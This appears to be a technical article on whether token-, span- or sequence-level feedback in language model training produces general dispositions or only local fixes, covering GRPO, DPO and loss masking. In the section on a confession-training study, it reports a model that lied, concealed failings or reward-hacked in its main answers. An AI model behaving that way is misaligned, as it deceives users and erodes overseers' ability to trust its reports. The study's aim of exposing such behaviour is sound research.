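# Token-level and span-level feedback in language model training: general dispositions or local fixes

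## What local feedback is and how to tell a disposition from a local fix

Local feedback is a training signal for part of a language model's response: a token (a word or part of a word that the model predicts at one time), a span (a run of consecutive tokens) or a single reasoning step. Sequence-level feedback is one score or preference for the whole response. Local feedback gives more information about where an answer went wrong, but it is much less clear whether it changes how the model behaves in general or only repairs the marked places.

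Suppose a patient on lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, asks a model whether ibuprofen is all right for a sore back. The model explains that taking the two together can raise blood pressure and strain the kidneys, and it suggests trying paracetamol first and asking the pharmacist. But it also says that three days of ibuprofen "will definitely do you no harm", which nobody can promise. A trainer can give the whole answer 8 out of 10, or can mark only those six words.

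In *CQA-Eval* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025), six physicians rated 300 answers to real patient questions, sometimes as a whole and sometimes sentence by sentence. They agreed more about correctness when they rated sentences (about 0.9, where 1 is full agreement) than when they rated whole answers (0.74). They agreed more about relevance when they rated whole answers (0.71) than when they rated sentences (about 0.3). Agreement on whether an answer communicates risks was poor either way. Local marks therefore look most trustworthy for errors that occur in one place, such as a false promise. They are less suited to a missing warning, because the trainer has no words to mark.

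### How a score reaches the tokens

A language model writes one token at a time. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far, then draws one, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product, which Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, write as

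$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. The logarithm turns this product into a sum with one term per token, and the usual training losses all work through that sum. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) puts the gradients of several standard methods (the directions in which they move the model's weights) into one common form:

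$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights and $c_t$ is a coefficient for token $t$. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates a given answer, sets every coefficient to 1. In reinforcement learning, the coefficient is the advantage plus a small term that keeps the model close to its starting point. The advantage measures how much better the token or response did than a baseline. *DRACO* (2026) describes it as a multiplier on each token's gradient. A positive advantage makes the token more likely in its context, a negative one makes it less likely, and an advantage of zero pushes it neither way.

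The two kinds of feedback differ little in this notation. Sequence-level feedback gives $c_t$ the same value at every position in a response, and local feedback lets it vary. In both cases, the same weights $\theta$ produce every token of every answer, so feedback on six words about ibuprofen also changes the weights that produce all other words. The formula doesn't determine how much the probabilities of those other words change, or in which direction.

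### One score for every token

*DeepSeekMath* also introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which developers have since adopted widely for training models to reason. For each prompt the model writes a group of $G$ answers (*DeepSeekMath* used 64), and a reward model or an automatic checker gives answer $i$ a reward $r_i$. The advantage is then

$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)} \quad \text{for every token } t \text{ of answer } i$$

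Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, which is the answer's reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the model answers the ibuprofen question four times and the answers score 8, 6, 6 and 4. The average is 6 and the standard deviation is about 1.41, so the best answer gets an advantage of +1.41, the middle two get 0 and the worst gets −1.41. If the answer with the false promise scored 8, the promise gets +1.41 along with the sound advice around it, and training makes the promise more likely.

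*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) proves the general version. If the only reward arrives at the end of a response and is not discounted for the delay, the GRPO advantage cannot depend on $t$, and filler gets the same credit as the decisive step. Sequence-level training can still remove the phrase. Over thousands of samples, answers with false promises should score a little lower than comparable answers without them, so the average update should make the promise less likely. But the signal is noisy, because a flaw that lowers the score by one point in ten is mixed with the effects of every other difference between the answers.

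Mishra and colleagues also suggest that uniform credit biases a model towards learning whole templates, which it then recombines poorly. If so, sequence-level feedback would be narrower than local feedback in this respect. But this is still a guess, because their experiment measured the geometry of one small model's gradients on school mathematics and did not test recombination.

In practice, tokens with the same advantage can contribute differently to the gradient, because GRPO limits how much changing a token's probability can improve the objective in one update. According to *Self-Credit* (2026), these differences are not credit for what each action contributed to the result.

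Shared openings matter more because, as Sullivan and Koller (2025) prove in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, when several answers in a group start with the same tokens, the pushes on those tokens average out. If the answers that scored 8 and 4 have the same first two sentences, +1.41 and −1.41 cancel there, leaving a net push only on the tokens after the two answers diverge. Sullivan and Koller found that such overlaps were frequent when they trained a model on mathematics. GRPO therefore does some local credit assignment without any change to the method, but only where sampled answers happen to diverge. After the last point where an answer diverges from another, all its remaining tokens share a single score.

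Developers can also make the coefficient vary on purpose. *DeepSeekMath* includes a variant that scores each reasoning step and gives each token the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later steps. *DRACO* replaces the single advantage with one per step. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) lists other methods that assign credit to subproblems, segments or individual tokens.

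### Preference pairs and reward models

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, train on a prompt $x$ with a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, and minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(s(y_w) - s(y_l))\big)\big], \qquad s(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

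The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training, and $\beta$ controls how closely the new model stays to it. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The term $s(y)$ measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more likely a response is now than it was under the reference model. The loss falls when $s(y)$ for the preferred response rises relative to $s(y)$ for the rejected one.

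The gradient raises the probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, with a single weight for the pair that is larger when the model still ranks them in the wrong order. Standard DPO is therefore also sequence-level feedback, but the trainer can still focus it by choosing pairs carefully. Suppose the trainer pairs the ibuprofen answer with a copy that differs only in reading "is unlikely to do you harm". The text before the edit has the same probability in both versions, so its terms cancel and the update starts at the edit. The terms for the text after the edit do not cancel exactly, because that text now follows different words. Token-level forms of DPO focus the feedback further by weighting the tokens separately.

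The scores in reinforcement learning often come from a second model. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) distinguishes outcome reward models, which give one score to a complete response, from process reward models (PRMs), which score each reasoning step separately. Sullivan and Koller treat an outcome model as a process model with a single step, the whole response. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), outcome rewards are easy to obtain wherever an automatic checker exists, but they do not show which step caused a failure. Step scores are denser but harder to collect, and a model can game them more easily if they are badly specified.

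### What counts as a disposition

A general disposition is a behavioural tendency that appears on prompts, topics and parts of a response that nobody marked in training. *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale* (Sadasivan, 2026) uses a similar definition, a stable tendency that appears across diverse tasks, independent of accuracy on any one of them. A local fix changes only the marked pattern and its near repetitions. In the ibuprofen case, the disposition would be something like claiming no more certainty than the evidence supports, while the local fix would only stop the model from writing "will definitely do you no harm". Sometimes the trainer wants only the local fix. For example, someone who corrects one wrong dose would not want the model to start expressing doubt about every dose.

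Models don't obviously have stable tendencies. *EigenBench* (2025) crossed five models with five persona instructions, such as "utilitarian" or "empathetic", and scored the 25 combinations for value alignment. The persona explained 79% of the variation in the scores and the underlying model 21%. So part of a model's behavior does persist when the prompt changes, but the prompt mattered much more in that experiment.

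Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) are more sceptical in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*. They gave 56 models personality and risk tests designed for humans. On the personality inventory, 81–90% of the variation between models came from a tendency to favour one end of the answer scale regardless of the item, compared with 9–16% in humans. They could detect this because the inventory included items with opposite meanings. Somebody who agrees with "I worry about things" ought to disagree with "I keep my cool", but models that rated one item high tended to rate the other high too. If all the items had pointed in the same direction, this tendency would have looked like a stable personality.

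Asking a model about its own tendencies is not a reliable way to tell a disposition from a local fix. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) cautions that a model may not behave according to the dispositions it claims to have.

Sadasivan trained a model of 0.6 billion parameters on 1,085 examples of careful, self-checking answers and at first measured a gain of 33.9 points in awareness of uncertainty. The gain vanished when the judge graded both models under identical instructions. The trained model scored 12.07 out of 25 and the original 12.39. The trained model had picked up phrases like "let me reconsider", but when a scripted user told it that its first answer was wrong, it recovered 7.5% of the time, down from 10.5% before training. The models were small and the training used whole answers, so the result is not evidence about local feedback as such. It does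 show that a model can use the wording of a disposition widely without having the ability behind it.

### Five tests

Five tests together can separate a disposition from a local fix. Each compares the model's behaviour before and after training.

1. The same error on a new prompt. Another patient asks about ibuprofen with a different blood-pressure drug. If the marked promise comes back as often as before, training repaired one answer, and the fix is about as local as it could be. If the promise is gone, not much follows, because a local fix also covers near repetitions.

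2. An unlisted near variant. The model could write "perfectly safe" or "zero risk", which no trainer marked. A drop in these phrases counts for a disposition. If they stay as common as before, or take the place of the marked phrase, the model has learned to avoid a string of words.

3. An unrelated topic or task. While fixing a program, the model might write that a patch "will definitely stop the crashes". Fewer overclaims of this sort are the best single sign of a disposition, since neither the subject nor the task resembles the training data. An improvement that stops at the edge of medicine counts for a local fix, though a fairly broad one.

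4. Another part of the same response. Suppose the trainers only ever marked closing reassurances. If overclaims also become rarer in the opening explanation, that counts for a disposition. If they disappear from the closing lines alone, or move from there to the opening, the fix was local.

5. Persistence after further training. Developers train the model on something else, perhaps code, and run the other four tests again. A broad improvement that survives counts for a disposition, and one that fades suggests that the first round of training had only covered the old tendency over. The survival of a narrow change proves little, because a model could go on avoiding one phrase indefinitely.

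All five need a control like the one Meyer and colleagues used, a question on which the disposition and the surface habit lead to opposite answers. For example, a patient who asks whether antibiotics cure the common cold should get a flat no. If the model now hedges on that question as well, the training has generalised the surface habit of hedging rather than the disposition.

Many results will fall between a general disposition and a local fix. For example, overclaims might drop by 80% on new medical prompts, by 50% in unlisted wordings and by 10% in programming. The effect would then extend beyond the marked phrase but weaken as the test cases differ more from the training examples. Either label alone would omit the most useful finding, which is how quickly the effect weakens. Interpreting the figures also requires a comparison with a second model trained on the same answers with whole-response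 scores, because the improvement might come entirely from more training on medical questions and not from the marks.

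## How a loss on one span changes text outside it

Feedback on one span can change other text in two ways. First, an update that makes a marked phrase less likely also changes the weights the model uses to compute every other phrase. Second, in reinforcement learning, a penalty late in a response can also penalize the tokens that led up to it. A developer can avoid this second effect by applying the penalty only to the marked tokens. The effect of shared weights is harder to limit and needs an extra constraint such as logit anchoring, which holds other outputs near their old values.

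### Shared weights

Take a marked token $m$ and an unmarked token $u$, each in its own context, and write $\ell_m$ and $\ell_u$ for the logarithms of their probabilities. One update with learning rate $\eta$ and coefficient $c$ (negative for a penalty) moves the weights from $\theta$ to

$$\theta' = \theta + \eta\, c\, \nabla_\theta \ell_m$$

If the step is small, the change in $\ell_u$ is roughly its gradient times the change in the weights:

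$$\ell_u(\theta') - \ell_u(\theta) \;\approx\; \nabla_\theta \ell_u \cdot (\theta' - \theta) \;=\; \eta\, c\; \nabla_\theta \ell_u \cdot \nabla_\theta \ell_m$$

So the effect on the unmarked token is the learning rate times the coefficient times the inner product of two gradients, which is found by multiplying them weight by weight and adding up the results. If the inner product is positive, the two tokens become more or less likely together. If it is zero, the unmarked token's probability doesn't change, and if it is negative, one token becomes more likely and the other less likely.

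For example, suppose a very small model chooses only between a flat promise and a hedge. Its score for the promise is a weighted sum of three features of the context: whether the model is reassuring someone, whether the subject is medicine, and whether the subject is programming. The ibuprofen answer has features (1,1,0), and a reassurance about a software patch has features (1,0,1). The logistic function turns the score into the probability of the promise. With all three weights at zero, that probability is 50% in both contexts.

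Now a trainer penalises the promise in the ibuprofen answer, with $c = -1$ and a learning rate of 0.4. The gradient of the log-probability is $(1-p)$ times the feature list, which gives (0.5, 0.5, 0), so the weights become (−0.2, −0.2, 0). The score for the promise falls by 0.4 in the ibuprofen context but by only 0.2 in the patch context, because the patch context shares one of the two active features. The probability of the promise falls to about 40% in the ibuprofen context and 45% in the patch context.

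The ratio stays at one half however long the trainer keeps marking this answer, because every update is a multiple of (1,1,0). When the probability of the promise has fallen to 1.8% for ibuprofen, it is still 11.9% for the patch. The probability doesn't change in a context with features (0,0,1), and it rises in one with features (−1,0,1).

In this model, the weight on reassurance is the general disposition and the weight on medicine is the local fix. A single marked answer changes both equally because it gives no basis for distinguishing them. Marking answers on several topics provides that basis. If the trainer gives equal pushes in two topics, each with its own feature, an unmarked third topic moves two-thirds as far as the marked ones. With nine marked topics, an unmarked one moves 90% as far. This is only arithmetic about a toy model, but it suggests that the variety of the marked examples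 matters as well as their number.

Real models have billions of weights and no tidy feature list, so researchers have to measure which examples move together. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, applied this kind of analysis to language models. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, derives the general form, which splits the effect of learning one example on another into three factors:

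- how far the model's current prediction on the trained example is from its target, which supplies the push
- how similar the two examples are, in the sense of how the model's outputs on them depend on the same weights
- the model's current prediction on the other example, which rescales the result

Ren demonstrates this on a network that learns to read handwritten digits. One large update on a picture of a 4 also raised the probability of the label "4" for a picture of a 9, and hardly affected a picture of a 0. The ranking of how strongly digits influenced each other stayed fairly stable through most of training, so these effects could build up. The approximation covers only plain gradient descent with small steps and leaves out the momentum that many practical training methods add.

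Similarity here depends on the model and may not match a reader's judgment. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this could explain some hallucinations, since a fine-tuned model might answer question A with phrases or facts it learned from the response to question B. In the ibuprofen case, a correction could spread to an unrelated answer that is similar by the model's measure, yet leave unchanged the answer to a patient's question that a doctor would consider nearly identical.

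A trainer also can't count on the direction of the effect on other tokens. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) proves that when a trainer gives each target token a non-negative weight, the direct effect at that position always favours the target over any alternative. But the update also passes through the shared network, where its effect on other tokens can have either sign. A larger weight makes that effect larger but doesn't determine its sign.

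Penalising one token can also make other tokens at the same position less likely. Suppose that after "three days of ibuprofen" a model gives "should" a probability of 90%, "may" 9% and "will" 1%, and a trainer penalises "will". In a softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, the penalty lowers the score of "will" and raises the other scores in proportion to their current probabilities. After a step of size 1 on the scores, "will" falls to 0.2% and "should" rises to 95.6%, but "may" falls to 4.3% even though it wasn't penalised. Ren and Sutherland call the severe form of this the squeezing effect, and use it to explain why running DPO for too long can make even the preferred responses less likely.

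### Credit for earlier text

The second kind of spread comes from how reinforcement learning assigns advantages, and it doesn't depend on similarity between tokens. In the step-scoring variant of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath*, a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores of its own step and all later ones. Suppose the ibuprofen answer starts with an explanation that scores +0.5, then gives some advice that also scores +0.5, and ends with the false promise, which scores −1.5. Tokens in the promise get −1.5, tokens in the advice get −1.0 and tokens in the explanation get −0.5, so training makes the explanation less likely even though it was good.

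A model can learn to avoid openings that tend to end in a false promise only if the later penalty also applies to the opening. Over many samples, an explanation that leads equally often to honest endings should receive enough positive credit to offset the negative, but with few samples it may not. Imitation and DPO don't pass credit or penalties back to earlier text in this way. If two responses in a DPO pair differ only in their last sentence, the earlier text can change only through shared weights.

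### Training on a fifth of the tokens

One way to find out how far a loss on a few tokens reaches is to delete the loss everywhere else. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, did this with reinforcement learning on mathematics. They chose the tokens by entropy, a measure of how undecided the model is at a given position:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p_{t,v} \log p_{t,v}$$

Here $p_{t,v}$ is the probability of vocabulary item $v$ at position $t$. Entropy is near zero when one token is almost certain, and 0.693 when two tokens each have probability 0.5. In over a million tokens of reasoning by Qwen3-8B, about half had entropy below 0.01 and only 20% were above 0.672. The uncertain positions often held words such as "however", "since" and "suppose", where an argument can change direction, while the near-certain ones often held word endings or pieces of a formula.

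Wang and colleagues then trained three Qwen3 base models (models without later instruction training) on about 17,000 problems. They used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and set the coefficient to zero for all but the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch. Compared with training on all tokens, this raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 66.6% to 70.7% for the 32-billion-parameter model, from 61.4% to 64.4% for the 14-billion one, and from 53.7% to 54.2% for the 8-billion one. Training the 8-billion one only on the other 80% of tokens made it much worse.

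When Wang and colleagues applied the loss to only some tokens, the effect extended well beyond those tokens. The 32-billion-parameter model's answers averaged about 7,200 tokens, compared with 5,800 under full training. The model also did better than the fully trained version on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, although its training data was mainly mathematics. But each response still received a single reward based on its final answer, so the result doesn't show whether a person's objection to one phrase would also change text outside that phrase.

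Entropy also identifies important tokens better on some tasks than on others. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Is Not Enough*, reproduced the advantage of training on high-entropy tokens in mathematics, where a random selection of tokens did substantially worse. On problems with images, however, training on the top 20% of tokens by entropy scored 56.54 on average, while training on all tokens scored 57.11. The model was often confident about tokens that depended on the image, so selecting by entropy missed 41% of the most image-dependent ones. Selecting tokens by both entropy and dependence on the image raised the score to 58.82.

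*Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) gives a bound that helps explain why confident positions matter so little in text. If a model writes the same token 999 times in 1,000, nearly all good and bad answers will contain that token, so the reward gives almost no information about whether to change it. The bound rules out large average shifts with reward at such positions. A confident position can still be important, for example when a model states a wrong dose with full confidence.

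### How few token choices change

Several groups have studied the same question in models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, with a loss on every token, by counting the positions where the models' predictions changed. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba gave the same text to a 32-billion-parameter base model and its trained versions and compared their next-token probabilities. On competition mathematics, the probabilities were nearly unchanged at more than 83% of positions after training with DAPO, and at more than 98% after SimpleRL, a more conservative GRPO recipe.

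The team then swapped tokens between the models at positions where the models' predictions differed strongly. The table gives the results on the 2024 problems from AIME, a difficult American school competition.

| Training method | Model that wrote most of the text | Share of tokens swapped in from the other model | Accuracy before the swaps | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | base | 3.9% | 8.2% | over 25% |
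| SimpleRL | trained | 5.0% | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| DAPO | base | 7.8% | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | trained | 10.1% | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

Swapping a few dozen to a few hundred tokens per response was enough to raise the base model's accuracy to that of the trained model, or to remove the trained model's gain. Accuracy changed gradually with the number of swaps, so no single token was decisive. Many of the swapped words looked interchangeable to a human reader.

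Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, compared four pairs of base and trained models and found that they disagreed at 1.0% to 4.1% of positions. At these positions, the trained model's most likely token was on average about second in the base model's ranking, and almost always in its top five. Replacing the base model's token at every disagreement reproduced the trained model's accuracy exactly. This match is weak causal evidence, because both models always wrote their single most likely token, so correcting every disagreement recreates the trained model's answer. The small number of corrections needed is more informative, as is the finding that random substitutions at these positions brought no improvement.

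The training experiment by Akgül and colleagues is better evidence. They applied a loss only where the base model was uncertain, pushing it towards tokens from its own correct answers and away from tokens in its incorrect ones. They kept all other tokens close to their original probabilities. Training used tens of problems and took minutes on a single processor, and it matched or exceeded full reinforcement learning on mathematics benchmarks.

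*What Broke & Why* (2026) found that the 10% of tokens where the base model was most uncertain accounted for 70.3% of the total shift from reinforcement learning, and the more uncertain half accounted for 99.8%. This measurement, too, used only mathematical text.

Changing a few tokens can greatly change a response, because each new token becomes context for everything after it. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a base model answer 120 AIME problems, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' most likely tokens differed, at about 4% of positions. They sampled all other tokens from the base model, so the result could differ from the trained model's own answer. Accuracy rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, compared with 19.3% for the trained model, and the average answer nearly doubled in length, from 3,248 tokens to 6,217.

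Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", with no further intervention, recovered 35% of the improvement. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) also found that the gap between base and trained models was widest at the first two positions, and there a forced opening recovered most of the gain. Zhang and colleagues found that later choices contributed more on their problems. When they made the base model use its own most likely token wherever the two models disagreed, accuracy reached only 14.7%, so most of the later benefit came from the specific tokens the trained model chose.

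These results are partly encouraging for local feedback because a change at a few decision points can redirect a whole answer. A model choosing between "is unlikely to" and "will definitely" may well be at such a point. But redirecting an answer does not show that the model has acquired a general disposition. The measurements come overwhelmingly from reasoning problems with checkable answers, and a trained model could differ from its base at 2% of positions in mathematics and at none in medical advice.

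When the Qwen Pilot Team compared supervised fine-tuning with DAPO, a reinforcement learning method, supervised fine-tuning shifted many more token probabilities, and the shifts occurred throughout the response. If a trainer replaces a bad sentence with a better one for the model to copy, the change may therefore be less sparse than it would be under reinforcement learning.

### A reward confined to a confession

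In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI rewarded one part of an output separately from the rest. They trained GPT-5 Thinking to follow its main answer with a confession, a report on whether the answer had complied with its instructions. They rewarded the confession only for honesty, and that reward counted neither for nor against the main answer, so the model lost no reward by admitting that it had cheated. Of the two routes, this design removes credit for earlier text but leaves the shared weights.

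The tests covered hallucination, instruction-following, scheming and reward hacking, in situations unlike those used in training. When the model lied or left out a failing in its main answer, it often admitted this in the confession, and training made the confessions modestly more honest. So honesty in the confession, the part of the output that earned the reward, extended to new situations. But OpenAI presents confessions as a way to expose misbehaviour rather than prevent it, and a model that misleads the user in its main answer and then admits it on request has not become honest in general. The experiment gives better evidence that two parts of one output can behave differently than that honesty spreads from one part to the other.

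An answer and the reasoning that produces it are harder to keep separate, because training pressure on final outputs has been found to alter the reasoning text too.

### What a loss mask removes and what it leaves

A loss mask removes a token from the training loss but leaves it in the text as context. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on the ibuprofen answer and masks "will definitely do you no harm". The model is no longer trained directly to write those six words, but it still learns to predict the text that follows them. If the next sentence is "So there is no need to ask your pharmacist", the model learns to continue a false promise in that way. The loss on the other words also changes the shared weights, which can make the masked phrase more or less likely.

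Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *EKLAV*, point out that the loss on an answer can send a gradient back through masked reasoning, because later tokens draw on the model's internal representation of the masked ones. They trained models to judge how relevant documents were to a query, showing them a larger model's reasoning but applying the loss only to the final answer. At test time, when the models had to write their own reasoning, they stated their first verdict later than models trained to copy the larger model's text (76% of the way through rather than 44%) and reversed fewer of their decisions (5% rather than 16%).

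Besides applying the mask, the method moved part of the larger model's reasoning into the prompt as a hint, and the mask did not work without it. When Singh and colleagues kept the mask but dropped the hint, one model's ranking score fell from 34.2 to 30.3, below the 31.5 from copying the full reasoning.

*Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (2026), by Yuan, Lin and colleagues, most clearly separates what a mask affects from what it doesn't. They corrupted about 10% of the tokens in a training corpus, using either random words or wrong words that fitted the preceding text. In separate runs, the corruption affected only what the model had to predict, only what it read as context, or both. They then measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text.

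The plausible errors did less damage than the random ones as prediction targets, but more as context. The model can presumably learn to discount a random word because it is out of place, whereas a plausible wrong word looks like a sound basis for predicting the next one. The same reversal appeared in three model families, including Qwen3 models that had already been pretrained.

This is a problem for masking, because the errors people most want to remove tend to be plausible. When Yuan and colleagues masked exactly the corrupted positions, the damage from plausible errors did not shrink. Marking those positions as unreliable in the input, so that the model could use the warning as it read, undid about 40% of the damage. These experiments involved pretraining on corrupted text rather than feedback on a model's answers, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But the false promise about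 ibuprofen is the same kind of error, since it is fluent and fits the text before it.

Developers sometimes want a model to respond to a token without being trained to write it. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes models that saw an invented marker word throughout an intermediate stage of training, with the loss masked wherever the marker was the token to predict. The models still learned to respond to the marker. After later fine-tuning on risky advice, the masked version was markedly safer under an ordinary assistant prompt than an otherwise identical version without the mask. Why the mask helped so much is still unclear. But a developer who hopes to prevent emergent misalignment by masking the tokens that carry it faces a practical difficulty, because the model still reads those tokens and learns from what follows them.

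## Token-level forms of direct preference optimization

Standard DPO compares two whole responses using a sum over each response's tokens, and researchers have proposed several ways to change that sum so that some tokens count more than others. In most of these methods, a second model scores the tokens and no person marks anything. Experiments with these methods can show whether finer credit assignment helps, but they are weaker evidence about whether a trainer's objection to six words about ibuprofen would affect the model's other responses.

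### The reward that DPO gives each token

The term $s(y)$ in the DPO loss, a response's gain in log-probability over the reference model, splits into one part per token. With the factor $\beta$ included, the split is

$$\beta\, s(y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t, \qquad r_t = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big]$$

Each $r_t$ is the implicit reward of one token. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has cut the probability of "definitely" at one position in an answer from 20% to 5%, the implicit reward of that token is 0.1 × log(0.25), or about −0.14.

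That much follows from the rules of logarithms. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, prove something less obvious about what these rewards mean. Suppose that every token has a true reward $R_t$ and that the model has reached the optimum for it. Then

$$r_t = R_t + V(x, y_{\le t}) - V(x, y_{<t})$$

where $V$ is the value of an unfinished answer, roughly the reward the model can still expect from the rest of it. A token's implicit reward therefore includes its effect on everything that follows. If an ibuprofen answer is sound until the word "definitely", after which a false promise is almost certain, the expected reward drops at that word. "Definitely" then takes most of the penalty and "no harm" takes little. Over a whole response the values cancel, apart from the value of the prompt, which is the same for both responses and drops out of the comparison.

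DPO can in principle learn credit assignment from labels on whole answers. But these labels constrain only an answer's total reward, which can be divided among its tokens in many ways. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the training data determine how close the learned division comes to the true one.

Their evidence that DPO splits reward sensibly among tokens comes from a demonstration. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, then took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and introduced two errors, changing a salary of 38k to 250k and an entry-level position to a management position. The implicit rewards changed mainly at the altered tokens, although nobody had marked any tokens in training. This is encouraging, but the result is qualitative and concerns how the model scores a given text, which may differ from what it writes.

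### A pair that differs in one word

Suppose the preferred answer is "Three days of ibuprofen probably won't harm you, but ask your pharmacist", and the rejected one has "definitely" in place of "probably". Write $p$ for the words before the edit, $a$ and $b$ for the two adverbs, and $q_1, q_2, \dots$ for the words after it. If $d$ is the change in a token's log-probability since the reference model, the difference that DPO trains on is

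$$s(y_w) - s(y_l) = \big[d(p \mid x) - d(p \mid x)\big] + \big[d(a \mid x,p) - d(b \mid x,p)\big] + \sum_k \big[d(q_k \mid x,p,a,q_{<k}) - d(q_k \mid x,p,b,q_{<k})\big]$$

The first bracket is zero for any model weights, so its gradient is also zero. The second bracket compares the two adverbs in the same context. The terms in the third bracket do not cancel, because one copy of each word follows "probably" and the other follows "definitely".

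Some invented figures give a sense of the sizes:

| Word | Position | Reference model | Trained model | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "probably" | at the edit | 30% | 45% | +0.41 |
| "definitely" | at the edit | 20% | 5% | −1.39 |
| "but" | in the "probably" answer | 50% | 55% | +0.10 |
| "but" | in the "definitely" answer | 30% | 24% | −0.22 |

The adverbs contribute 1.79 to the difference and "but" contributes 0.32. If nothing else has changed, 15% of the total comes from a word that both answers contain. As a side effect, the push on that word makes the model more likely to leave out the warning "but ask your pharmacist" when it still makes the false promise.

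The size of this effect depends on how differently the model represents the two contexts. If the representations are nearly the same, the upward push on one copy of "but" nearly cancels the downward push on the other. In the job-offer summary, the unchanged words after the false salary kept similar rewards, which suggests that this near-cancellation is common.

### How the preferred answer can become less likely

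Since the loss depends only on a difference, it can fall while the preferred answer loses probability. If "probably" drops from 30% to 15% and "definitely" from 20% to 2%, the adverbs still contribute 1.61, almost as much as before, but 33 percentage points of probability have gone to other words. The terms for the shared opening cancel, so changes in the shared weights can make it less likely without raising the loss.

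In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the average log-probability of the preferred responses falls along with the loss. They produced it with a single prompt and a pair of one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1% at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

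Their explanation lies in how a model scores words. It represents the context as a list of numbers, the hidden state $h$, and each vocabulary item $v$ has a list of its own, $W_v$. The score of $v$ is the inner product of the two. DPO moves the hidden state in the direction $W_{\text{No}} - W_{\text{Never}}$, which changes the score of every word by an amount proportional to

$$W_v \cdot (W_{\text{No}} - W_{\text{Never}})$$

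Suppose agreement is the only feature that matters, and "Yes" has a value of +1, "No" −1 and "Never" −2. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves it in the positive direction, which also favors "Yes". A step of size 1 raises the score of "Yes" by 1 and lowers the score of "No" by 1 and "Never" by 2. If the probabilities started at 60% for "No", 30% for "Never" and 10% for "Yes", they would become 41%, 8% and 51%. "No" is now over five times as likely as "Never", up from twice as likely. The DPO objective has therefore improved, but the model's most likely answer is now "Yes". The squeezing effect that Ren and Sutherland described is a separate problem, since it can occur even when each word's score moves independently.

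In the ibuprofen pair, the direction from "definitely" to "probably" may well continue to "possibly" and "perhaps". Training on the pair could then teach the model to express more doubt than the trainer intended. The effect would extend beyond the marked word, but it would not be the disposition the trainer wanted. It should show up in the model's answers to the control question about antibiotics and colds. This is a guess based on the geometry, and nobody has shown that it happens with hedging words.

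In longer responses, Razin and colleagues found that displacement was worst when the model represented the preferred and rejected responses similarly. They measured this similarity with the CHES score, which adds up the hidden states over each response, takes the inner product of the two sums and subtracts the squared length of the preferred response's sum. Because of displacement, DPO training meant to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests instead cut its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. Minimal pairs are about as similar as two responses can be, so a trainer who uses them to focus the feedback also risks displacement.

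Rafailov and colleagues give another reason why preferred responses become less likely. Averaged over text generated by the reference model, the change in log-probability equals minus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the reference and the trained model. KL divergence measures how much two distributions differ and is never negative. Developers often train the reference model to imitate the preferred responses, so those responses must become less likely on average as soon as DPO moves the model away from the reference. This can't be the whole explanation, because Razin and colleagues also saw displacement in models that had skipped the imitation stage.

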